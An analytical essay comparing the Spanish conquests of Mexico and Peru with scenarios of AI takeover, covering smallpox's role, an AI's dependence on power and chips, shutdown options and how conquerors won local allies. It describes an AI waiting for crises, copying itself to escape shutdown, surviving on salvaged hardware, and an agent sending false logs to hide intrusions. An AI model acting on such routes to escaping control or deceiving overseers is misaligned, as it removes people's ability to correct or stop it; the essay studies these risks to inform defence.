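Smallpox reached Mexico a year after Cortés, though Barnett supposed that the diseases were already established when Cortés arrived. According to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*, it broke out on Hispaniola in December 1518 and spread from there to Cuba. Historian Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) traces its route from Cuba to Tenochtitlan. It reached the coast in April or May 1520 with the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez,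 which had been sent to arrest Cortés. An early report attributes its arrival to Cuban natives on the expedition, while most Spanish chronicles attribute it to an enslaved African. The disease then moved slowly inland and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1519 | Cortés and Tlaxcala make their alliance |
| November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan |
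| April–May 1520 | Smallpox reaches the coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive Cortés out of the city |
| September–October 1520 | Smallpox reaches the city |
| About the start of December 1520 | The new emperor, Cuitlahuac, dies of smallpox |
| May–August 1521 | Cortés besieges and takes the city |

Cortés had no help from an epidemic in anything he achieved up to the spring of 1520, including his alliance with Tlaxcala and his hold over Moctezuma. This supports Kokotajlo. But Cortés lost the only time he fought the whole city of Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached it, and he won only after the disease had spread through it. That sequence strongly supports Barnett, although it doesn't prove that smallpox made the difference, because Cortés also came back with many more native allies and with boats to control the lake.

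Spaniards who took part in the conquest thought disease had helped them. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought in the siege, later testified that the sickness killed more than a quarter of the native people and hastened the end of the war. He was asking the crown to reward him for his part in the fighting, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of disease. Bernal Díaz recalled that the Spaniards met no opposition when they returned to Texcoco, near the capital, in January 1521, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight. His account is weaker evidence because he wrote it in the 1560s, according to Virginia Tech's *Demographic Catastrophe*.

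Nobody knows how many people died in the smallpox outbreak of 1520. McCaa concludes that it killed between a tenth and a half of the people in central Mexico, perhaps near the middle of that range. He compared a large number of texts in Spanish and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and many of their neighbours. Some native annals, which recorded only the main events of each year, named 1520 for the disease. McCaa rejects the argument of another historian, Francis Brooks, that the outbreak was mild and killed no more people than smallpox did in Europe.

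The 90% figure in the exchange between Barnett and Kokotajlo therefore describes the population decline over a much longer period than the conquest. McCaa reports that most estimates for central Mexico put the decline over the whole sixteenth century above 50%, and probably above 75%. Two of the century's worst epidemics came in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlan fell, and forced labour, heavy taxes and ecological damage added to the losses. Kokotajlo later suggested that about 50% was closer for the time of the conquest.

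McCaa's range makes the arithmetic even more favorable to Kokotajlo. Losing between a tenth and a half of the population would reduce odds of 10,000 to 1 to between 9,000 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. Historians disagree about the starting population by more than the epidemic could have changed it. Their estimates for Mexico in 1519 range from 4.5 million to 30 million, so Cortés's 500 men were outnumbered by between 9,000 to 1 and 60,000 to 1.

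But these ratios leave out Cortés's native allies, who were dying of smallpox too. Kokotajlo argued that without smallpox, roughly half of the additional surviving warriors would have joined the Spaniards. He is probably right that numbers alone didn't decide the war, but Barnett's point about organisation remains.

### What the epidemic did to organisation

Barnett's mechanism appears in the Mexican evidence, but in a milder form than he described. Smallpox killed rulers, and in 1520 alliances depended on rulers. A new Mexica emperor normally began his reign by raiding subject towns to make them accept his authority. Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, died after about 80 days in power. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for such a campaign before Cortés returned and began winning over the subject towns one by one, often by diplomacy.

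Smallpox also killed lords who were on Cortés's side or soon would be, and this helped him too. Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for staying loyal to the Spaniards after their defeat, died of it, but luckily for Cortés, only after winning the argument. Cortés told the king that many chiefs were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the replacements. He had a strong motive to say this, because he was trying to justify having taken that power. But if it is even partly true, the epidemic let him fill positions of authority that he could not have emptied himself.

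The death rate was high partly because communities could not organise care for the sick. Spaniards mostly caught smallpox as children, and the survivors were immune. In Mexico it struck adults and children together, so there was often nobody well enough to fetch water or prepare food, and many of the sick starved. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of the American Southwest in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 died, or about 6%. In a settlement half that size that refused nursing, 163 died, or 74%. He considers it unproven that Europeans inherited resistance to smallpox.

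Tenochtitlan still functioned after the epidemic. It chose a new emperor and withstood a siege for eleven weeks, and a victory in the middle of the siege led tens of thousands of the attackers to go home. But the Mexica had lost a leader, many of their soldiers, and some of their hold over their subjects. In a war this close, those losses could have been enough to make them lose the city.

### Smallpox in Peru

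The Inca case looks stronger for Barnett at first. According to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and set off the civil war between his sons. Pizarro then arrived to find Atahualpa weakened and distracted. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993), a British Academy publication, counts the spread of smallpox to the Andes ahead of the Spaniards among the well-documented cases.

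In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013) dispute that smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac. They call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". It is almost entirely brief references in chronicles, few of which clearly state that Huayna Capac had the disease. Mexico, by contrast, has a broad range of sources for its first outbreak. Descriptions of Huayna Capac's mummy don't mention pockmarks either, and one rival diagnosis is bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If he died of a local disease, Pizarro was lucky that the civil war happened, and diseases carried by Europeans had nothing to do with it.

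Barnett's argument has another problem in Peru, whichever disease struck there. For months Pizarro governed by giving orders through the captive Atahualpa, which could work only if generals and officials still obeyed the emperor. If an epidemic had wrecked the chain of command, Atahualpa would have been of little use as a hostage. He had also just won a war between large armies, which requires considerable organisation. The civil war divided the Inca empire and left many people willing to work with Pizarro, but the state he captured was still functioning.

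Disease probably helped the Spaniards hold Peru more than it helped them seize it, because later epidemics reduced the population. But the decline was uneven. SMU's *440-year-old document sheds new light on native population decline* describes a colonial census of a community where forced work on coca plantations seems to have killed many of the young men. The community had unusually few children aged 10 to 14, which suggests an earlier period of hardship, but surprisingly many under 10, showing that its population had begun to recover.

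### Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Black Death

Other places offer a check on both theories, though none of them is a clean experiment.

Barnett used Africa as a case where Europeans had no epidemic to help them. But Africa also had diseases that killed Europeans, above all malaria, and Barnett noted that historians often credit the drug quinine with making the later conquests possible. Kokotajlo replied that this helps his case, because if illness kept Europeans out, Africa was not a fair test of technology and cunning. He is right, but that also means Africa can't be used as evidence that they succeed. Some Africans were also vulnerable to imported disease. PBS describes a smallpox epidemic at the Cape of Good Hope in 1713 that devastated the indigenous people, to the benefit of European colonists.

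Barnett thought Albuquerque took only ports because there was no epidemic in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. They can both be right, because Albuquerque's victories show only that disease was not necessary for beating a larger enemy in battle. He never tried to govern an empire of millions, so his victories don't show whether disease was necessary for that.

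Kokotajlo proposed another test, the Black Death, which killed about as large a share of Europe's people as he thought smallpox had killed in Mexico. He predicted, without having studied the period, that small bands of outsiders had not gone on to seize European kingdoms, and said he would count it against his argument if they often had. The prediction seems sound. England and France lost a large part of their populations from 1348 onwards and kept fighting the Hundred Years' War, so losses on this scale don't by themselves destroy a state. However, the plague also killed people in neighbouring states, and there was no immune army ready to invade. In Mexico, the Spaniards who regrouped in Tlaxcala were largely immune, though their allies were not.

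One reader of the original article quoted a military historian who would reject both explanations. He thinks the Old World's advantages were so large that any one of disease, steel, horses, ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough for the conquest. If he is right, the Spaniards did not need smallpox to win, but their advantage was also much larger than Kokotajlo claims, which makes them a worse precedent for an AI with a modest advantage.

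### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo at first partly conceded, adding a caveat to his article that a small force can conquer a large region "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading the three history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct. One of the books appears to be William Prescott's account of the two conquests, from the 1840s. Barnett had warned that historians did not take disease seriously as a cause until the 1960s, so Prescott is a poor authority on this question. Another was Charles Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited for the opposite view.

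Withdrawing the caveat was reasonable for the alliance with Tlaxcala and for Cortés's hold over Moctezuma, because both came before the smallpox epidemic. It was too hasty for the 1521 siege of Tenochtitlan, which Cortés might have won without smallpox, though nobody can be confident of that. In Peru the caveat is plainly true, because Pizarro arrived in the aftermath of a civil war, even if smallpox did not cause it.

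The Spaniards started epidemics without planning to, because their bodies carried diseases, and the epidemics weakened the defenders without any skill on the Spaniards' part. An AI would not get this advantage merely by arriving, so it would have to weaken the defenders some other way or face them at full strength. An AI that deliberately released a pathogen would be a separate danger, for which these accidental epidemics are not a precedent.

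If the siege could not have succeeded without smallpox, only Cortés's hold over Moctezuma remains as a precedent from Mexico, and he lost that within eight months. It is still a frightening example of how quickly an outsider can get close to power, but it gives much less reason to think that he can keep it.

Kokotajlo's fallback argument is that disorder is common even without disease, since wars and rebellions also produce factions that will side with an outsider. Barnett replied that an AI might not appear at such a moment, and that if it did, the cause of the disorder would deserve most of the attention. But an AI has an advantage here because it has no body to age. Pizarro was in his fifties when he captured Atahualpa and could not have waited another generation for a civil war. An AI could wait for a crisis for as long as people kept it running and did not replace it with a newer model.

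## Dependence on human infrastructure

While an AI waits for a crisis, people have to run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make new chips for it. If they all stopped, the AI would stop too. But the Spaniards in Mexico also depended on people they meant to rule, and the Mexica once came close to starving them out. The comparison therefore depends on what people could withhold in each case and how quickly withholding it would do harm.

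An attacker may need others' help to win control, to survive once it has control, or to grow. It can have one of these needs without the others. An AI might seize a government with little human help and then fail within weeks because nobody was maintaining the electricity grid. Another AI, with solar panels and a few robots in a desert, might survive for years without any prospect of taking over.

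### Maize, porters and a closed market

The Spanish conquerors depended on local people. Native armies helped them win, local women ground their maize, and porters carried their guns. When Cortés wanted boats on the lake around Tenochtitlan, thousands of Tlaxcalans carried the timbers over the mountains. After the conquest, Spanish settlers lived on tribute and forced labour under the encomienda, a system that assigned the people of particular towns to individual Spaniards.

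The people who supplied the Spaniards sometimes cut them off. In June 1520, after Cortés's deputy had massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, the Mexica closed the market in Tenochtitlan. In the traditional account, Cortés released Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac to get it reopened, but Cuitlahuac took charge of the revolt instead. Cortés fled about a week after returning to the city. Hunger was only one of the reasons, but without food he couldn't stay behind his walls and wait for help.

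Cortés recovered because Tlaxcala was willing to feed him. Permanently cutting off the Spaniards' food would have required every town within their reach to refuse them, including towns that hated the Mexica. Tenochtitlan was easier to starve because it stood on an island. In 1521 Cortés cut its aqueduct and stopped canoes from bringing in food.

Later settlers depended on native farmers for generations but still ruled them. A town that refused to hand over its maize could expect punishment, and usually faced it alone. So a ruling group can stay in power for a very long time while depending on its subjects' labour, if the subjects can't organise a refusal.

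Refusing to supply an AI with electricity takes effect quickly, because a data centre stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out. Refusing to supply chips takes longer to have an effect, because the ones the AI already has will keep working for years.

### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argued that an AI that killed everyone at once would lose as well, because it would depend on human infrastructure. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), he wrote. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone and had suggested in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI might look like everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second.

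Data centres draw electricity from power plants that people run. The plants contain many parts that can break, and other people make the replacements. The chips in data centres last about 5 to 7 years, by one estimate. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, in different parts of the world. Engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

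A simple calculation shows how urgent the chip problem would be. Suppose chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, the middle of Heninger's range. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/6):

| Years without new chips | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 4% |

To keep its numbers steady, the AI would have to replace a sixth of its chips every year. If it had all of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, it would need the equivalent of more than 3 million new H100s a year.

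The constant failure rate is a simplification. If chips mostly wear out with age, more would survive the first year than a constant rate implies, and fewer would survive the tenth. Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity, but an AI with no supplier would keep using them. Either way, an AI that killed everyone would have years to work out how to replace its chips, but perhaps only days or weeks to work out how to keep the power on.

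Heninger thinks a superintelligence might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but that it couldn't be confident without practising, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since most humans have good hands and still take years to learn a trade. If the AI practised beforehand, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to detect that an AI is manufacturing semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals.

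One reader complained that Heninger missed obvious partial solutions by not trying to solve these problems from the AI's side. That seems fair, but the argument still makes instant human extinction a strange plan for an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI with no long-term goals might not mind dying, but Heninger points out that it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

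He is less convincing about an AI that keeps people alive to work for it. He accepts that it could enslave or persuade the people it needs until it learned their skills, but he thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because it would need so many people in so many countries. However, the AI would not have to persuade most of them of anything unusual. Engineers already work at power stations and chip factories because someone pays them, so an AI that controlled their employers or governments would only need them to keep doing their jobs.

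### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

Early in 2026 Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as the milestone for when AI no longer needs people. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with physical infrastructure, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. An AI capable of running all of this would not qualify if people still did the work and there were too few robots to replace them.

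She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she described how it could happen. By the early 2030s, AI would probably beat the best human experts at anything they can do remotely from a computer. It could then use human physical labour to build robots. Perhaps within a year or two, the robots could gather raw materials, run the chip factories and repair the machines in them. In this scenario, people would do most of the physical work needed to replace themselves, and they might do it whether or not they still controlled the AI.

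Cotra agrees with Heninger that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive, but she thinks AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still needing people for important physical tasks. The encomienda is a historical example of conquerors controlling people whose labor they needed, although the settlers lived among the farmers and could send soldiers against them.

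### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by roughly forty years about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

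In Lee's experience, anything physical takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere. Waymo has self-driving cars, but it will take years more before most taxis are driverless.

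Lee thinks humanoid robots are further behind. Human hands have an enormous number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Once a prototype matches a person, he would allow 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable copies.

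Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she expects much better AI to make them useful. She also mentions that superintelligent AI could instead direct laboratory research and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

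They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work before then, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. Where training fell short, she thinks a fast-learning AI could work from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee replies that the routine work is probably automated already and that the remaining work is skilled repair.

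Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. If production starts at 10,000 a year, ten years of doubling gives about 10 million robots in total. Reaching 100 million, the low end of Lee's range, takes just over 13 years, and reaching a billion takes between 16 and 17. Cotra's ten-year estimate therefore requires faster growth, fewer robots than Lee thinks necessary, or some other technology. But producing that many robots wouldn't take fifty years either, unless the doubling is slow to start. Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

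For a takeover, a milestone short of full self-sufficiency may matter more. Cotra describes an AI population that still needs some unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so the AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He rejects her suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough, because the jobs are spread around the world. If an AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He suggests tens of millions, though he later says he doesn't know the number.

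Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and she would like someone to measure how fast the number falls. Once it falls to hundreds or thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep an AI going. While it is in the tens of millions, an AI needs a functioning human economy. This dependence protects people against sudden extinction but doesn't give them a veto, because tens of millions of workers in many countries would find it as hard to organise a refusal as the towns of colonial Mexico did.

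### Rebuilding from salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive with far less than a working industrial economy. He imagines that all humans die and one AI remains, as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots remotely. The robots find another chip and solar panel to run a second AI, build more robots from scavenged parts, and repair each other.

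Solar cells can last 30 years. Byrnes says graphics chips have reportedly lasted for decades too, and an AI that couldn't buy more would keep them clean and cool. Cheap robots without fingers can already cook a meal under remote control. It would be a long time before the AIs could make their own chips, but nobody would be left to interrupt them.

He also thinks they could use a much simpler chip industry than ours. Today's factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light because it is fast, but the machines are extraordinarily hard to build. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with simpler machines, but so slowly that a factory might need millions of them. No human company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors might not care about the expense.

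A commenter objected that salvaged robots, solar panels and chips would be useless within weeks or months because they depend on constant maintenance by a modern economy. He expected the grid to collapse within days, ending any attempt to rebuild, and based that timing on informal answers from internet forums. He had been thinking of an AI that ran on the grid. When Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario had its own solar panel, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

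An H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 17 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt solar panel in a fairly sunny place produces about 2 kilowatt-hours a day, so running one chip day and night would take eight or nine panels and some batteries. The largest current models need more than one chip. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and would need about 120 panels, which is a small solar farm. Data centres have many such servers. It would be harder to get robots that can wire all this together and keep repairing each other. Lee's doubts about durability apply even more to these robots than to robots supported by a factory.

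Byrnes's argument is strongest for a future AI that needs very little computing power, which is the kind he expects. The commenter expected the first very powerful AI to need much more. If Byrnes is right, Heninger's argument is much weaker, because an AI could kill everyone and try to get by with a few hundred well-equipped sites. This would still be risky, because the AI would be relying on skills it had never tested together.

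### Cutting the power

Dependence helps the defenders only if they can find the AI and bear the losses from cutting it off. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. Finding one that has escaped could be effectively impossible.

Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how, in 2026, the US government used an export-control order, sent by letter, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't tell its American users from the rest, so it disabled access for everyone, and British customers lost the service without warning. The models were not resisting, though, and the order cut off access to them without destroying them.

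Shutting down an AI would be harder if the company or the AI did not cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI fast enough. Cutting it is the last of six steps in the paper's plan. Before that, the developer might spot the problem, revoke the AI's passwords or shut down the model, the data centre's operator might switch off the building, and network companies might disconnect it. Even cutting the electricity might not work at once. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on their own backup power.

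Colgan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that a medium-sized firm runs on rented machines, outside the control of the underlying model's developer. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owners false logs to hide this. It isn't especially powerful, and the authorities could find the building, but they would still need someone to act or a court to order action. If the agent could copy itself to other machines first, cutting the power would probably be useless. A model could also run, and so hide, in many more places than could have trained it.

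Vermeer (2025) examines the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. He considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

| Option | What it would take | Why it might fail | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
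| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland US strongly; about 150 for a tenth of the world's land | Buildings shield electronics, and the AI could restore itself from backups | Severe damage to power grids, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down internet routing | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign | The AI could set up other routes | Disruption to finance, public safety and industrial control systems |
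| Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the US | Stored copies would work for about a day, and the AI could use the numbers directly | Most websites and services become unreachable |
| Disconnecting cables and internet exchanges | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites and private networks would remain | Some regions could lose their connections entirely |
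| Releasing other AI to hunt it or compete for its machines | Tools that don't exist yet | The rogue AI could be more capable | The new AI could also escape control |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. Shutting down parts of the internet would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The pulses would make sense only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt the people fighting it, and nobody could test that in advance.

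His conclusion is less bleak if the AI still depends on people. He assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and he leaves out cutting the power to individual data centres because that wouldn't have a global effect. So he is asking what people could do after losing the leverage that Heninger describes. A grid collapse would do much more harm to an AI that needed human engineers.

People can't switch off a region's electricity to stop an AI without also cutting power to the region's water pumps and hospitals, so they would want to restore it as soon as possible. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a surviving AI would probably stay hidden, and the temptation to restore the disabled infrastructure could be very strong. The Mexica did not have this problem when they closed their market, because they could refuse to feed the Spaniards and go on eating.

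A shutdown can range from a single chip to a whole data centre, and the damage grows with its breadth (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). This favours acting early, while the AI is still in one place. A shutdown also becomes more damaging as society comes to rely on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI is running power grids, communications and the financial system, it may be impossible to shut it down without disrupting civilisation. People would then depend on the AI while it still depended on them, and the AI might be better placed to make threats.

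Dependence therefore helps the defenders most during entry, when an AI is running on known machines and few people need it. During seizure, they have to recognise the danger and agree to act before it spreads. Once an AI holds power, workers at the power station may still be able to switch it off, but they would have to defy whoever was in charge.

### Whether an AI would have to invent anything

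Cortés and Pizarro did not need to invent anything to win. Even the boats Cortés used on the lake at Tenochtitlan were an ordinary European design, built from local timber and the rigging and ironwork of the ships he had scuttled. Kokotajlo claims that an AI could also do without new physical technology. This could still be true if the AI depended on people, because it could take over first and then rule the people whose labour it still needed.

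Operating without those people would be harder. Most of what the salvage plan uses already exists, such as solar panels, graphics chips and crude robots, but the plan also needs AI that can operate the robots as well as a good mechanic would. Running the whole chip industry without people would require robots more dexterous and durable than any yet built. Better engineering might be enough to produce them, but Lee thinks it could take more, because a human finger heals after a cut and nobody knows how to manufacture a hand that does. He compares this to aircraft, which outperform birds in some respects, although nobody is close to building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

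According to Cotra, AIs would need new science to grow without limit. If they multiplied far beyond their present numbers, they would exhaust the materials and power sources that today's technology relies on, and would have to keep finding substitutes. She expects them eventually to run on hardware we wouldn't recognise.

An AI that wants to do without people would need to invent ways to replace their labor. The conquests are no precedent for this, since the Spaniards never tried to do that. Invention takes experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. An AI that had already taken over could run them openly, using human workers. It might not need the experiments at all if companies had automated the mines and factories for profit before the takeover. An AI would most need a breakthrough if it wanted to get rid of people before anyone had built the machines to replace them.

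## Being seen as foreign and winning local allies

Until someone builds those machines, an AI that seeks power needs human allies. Cortés won tens of thousands of local allies, although everyone in Mexico could see that he was a foreigner. An AI speaks the language of the people it deals with, and they may already use it for everyday tasks such as rewriting emails.

Being foreign here means being recognised as an outsider with interests of one's own. Someone can hold a position in an institution and still be foreign, as when a king hires a foreign general to command his army.

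### Gods, sorcerers or ambassadors

The evidence is weak for the popular story that the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as he had promised. This matters because the conquest would be a poor precedent for an AI takeover if it had depended on a mistake that nobody is likely to repeat. The historian Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Cortés never claimed it in his letters. One of the first to print that the Mexicans saw the Spaniards as gods was his former secretary, López de Gómara, in 1552, and he had never crossed the Atlantic.

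The fullest version of the story is in the Florentine Codex, which Nahua assistants compiled for a Spanish friar from the 1550s onwards. The old men they interviewed had probably fought in the war when young, but they would not have sat in Moctezuma's council. In the same text, an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, is taken for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, so the year Cortés landed can't explain why he was identified with the god. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Mesoamerica* (2024) also treats the story as a later invention and finds no evidence that Moctezuma treated Cortés as a god when they met.

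The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". According to Townsend, the word could also mean a capricious, powerful being, or a person who impersonated one in a ceremony. The Nahuas normally described people by their home town or social role, and the Spaniards had neither in the world the Nahuas knew. The conquistador Bernal Díaz tells a story about Cortés sending out Heredia, an old musketeer who was scarred, lame and blind in one eye, to play a *teotl*. Townsend thinks this makes sense only if the local people imagined the Spaniards as bizarre sorcerers who owed allegiance to nobody and might be turned against the Aztec tax collectors.

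Moctezuma used his intelligence service to track the Spaniards. He had the coast watched from 1517, sent painters to record the number of men, horses and ships, and received constant reports from messengers as Cortés marched inland. He offered the Spaniards annual tribute to turn back and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. He then let them into his capital. Townsend argues that he did so because he knew they won battles in open country, and because he would have faced revolts among his subjects if he fought near the capital and did not win quickly. López de Gómara adds that he thought it dishonourable to attack a handful of strangers who said they were ambassadors.

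Townsend thinks the Spaniards then lived in Tenochtitlan as guests for about five months. She dates Moctezuma's arrest to April 1520, when Narváez's landing left Cortés with nothing to lose. Noticonquista (2021) credits the historian Matthew Restall with showing that the emperor's supposed surrender probably never happened. If Townsend and Restall are right, Cortés controlled Moctezuma for about 80 days, by one colonial estimate, and the precedent for a quick seizure of power is weaker than Kokotajlo's account suggests. A few hundred men got into the palace because Moctezuma thought receiving them was safer than fighting them. They took him prisoner only when they were desperate, and soon lost the city.

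There is less evidence for Peru. Kokotajlo says the Incas concluded early that the Spaniards were mere men, and Mexico News Daily's *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?* reports that the writer Anna Della Subin found similarly shaky translations behind claims that Pizarro seemed divine. Atahualpa instead misjudged what Pizarro would do. Kokotajlo suggests he doubted that Pizarro had the will, or perhaps the ability, to kidnap him. People can also misjudge what an AI will do, however well they think they know it.

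### Malintzin

As a foreigner, Cortés also needed help to talk to local people. His interpreter, Malintzin, was an enslaved young woman whom Chontal Maya rulers gave him in 1519, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. At first she translated from Nahuatl into Maya, and a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya translated that into Spanish. Her skill as a diplomat helped turn enemies into allies. But Cortés had to trust her because he had no good way to check what she told either side, while Moctezuma's people could watch everything the Spaniards did.

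Having so few interpreters may also have protected the Spaniards. A Mexica lord who wanted to bribe one of Cortés's captains would have struggled to do it without Malintzin finding out. This is only part of an answer to Kokotajlo's question about why the locals didn't play the Spaniards off against each other, because the Mexica did know about Narváez and planned to exploit his split with Cortés.

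An AI can negotiate with thousands of people at once, in every major language, without any of them knowing about the others. But it is much easier to question than Cortés was, because anyone can ask it the same question in a hundred separate conversations and compare the answers. An AI that lied clumsily would soon contradict itself.

### Why Tlaxcala wanted the Spaniards

Tlaxcala had been at war with the Mexica for almost a century. Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, describes a stalemate that favoured the Mexica and that neither side had the strength or the will to break. John Walker of Warfare History Network writes that an Aztec blockade had cut Tlaxcala off from cotton and salt. The Spaniards were a few hundred foreigners with unfamiliar weapons, and an alliance with them offered Tlaxcala a chance to end the stalemate and the blockade.

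The Spaniards were also useful in the rivalry between Tlaxcala's rulers. In Ross Hassig's *Xicotencatl*, the ruler Maxixcatzin controls the main market, while Xicotencatl, another ruler's son, commands the army. Beating the Spaniards would have made Xicotencatl stronger, so Maxixcatzin had a reason to want peace, whatever he thought of them.

Townsend puts more weight on fear. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten villages, and that the Tlaxcalans preferred becoming vassals to seeing their houses destroyed and their families killed. Navarrete, who generally stresses what the local rulers wanted, agrees that the Tlaxcalans would have beaten the Spaniards if the Spaniards had not started raiding civilians. So the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards partly because they saw an opportunity and partly to stop the raids.

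Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans, who had little reason to trust their new Spanish allies, tested them. Cholula, a day's march away, had recently switched from Tlaxcala's side to the Aztecs'. In October 1519 Cortés went there and massacred its nobles. The Spaniards claimed they were preventing an ambush by a hidden Aztec army, but Hassig doubts that such an army could have got there in time. He argues that the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack, which removed a threat to them, restored their influence in Cholula and committed the Spaniards to war with the Aztecs. Hassig infers this from the Tlaxcalans' motives, but it explains the detour to Cholula better than the Spanish account does.

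When the Spaniards came back defeated in 1520, the Tlaxcalan rulers insisted on better terms before they would feed Cortés, according to Navarrete. Hassig says the new demands included lordship over Cholula and two other neighbouring cities.

Nobody knows exactly how many local warriors besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521. Hassig mentions a Tlaxcalan army reported at 60,000, and a second army from Tlaxcala and two of its allies. Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards in a muster at the end of April, which Townsend quotes. Kokotajlo said in the discussion after his talk that 98% of Cortés's army was native, which would mean about 44,000 allies for those 900 Spaniards. Oxford University Press says Spaniards made up less than 1% of the army, which would mean more than 89,000 allies. Raising the native share from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the estimated number of allies, so the percentages are much less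 precise than they sound.

### Who was using whom

Noticonquista argues that Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but his allies suggested or imposed a series of campaigns to break up the Mexica tribute network first. Several of the towns he "conquered" in late 1520 had rival ruling families, and the Spaniards helped one family push out the other. A faction of the royal house of Texcoco used the Spaniards in the same way. Navarrete describes Gonzalo Mazatzin Moctezuma, a ruler in the Mixteca region who made an agreement with Cortés and then conquered his neighbours under the flag of the king of Spain, with no Spaniards present.

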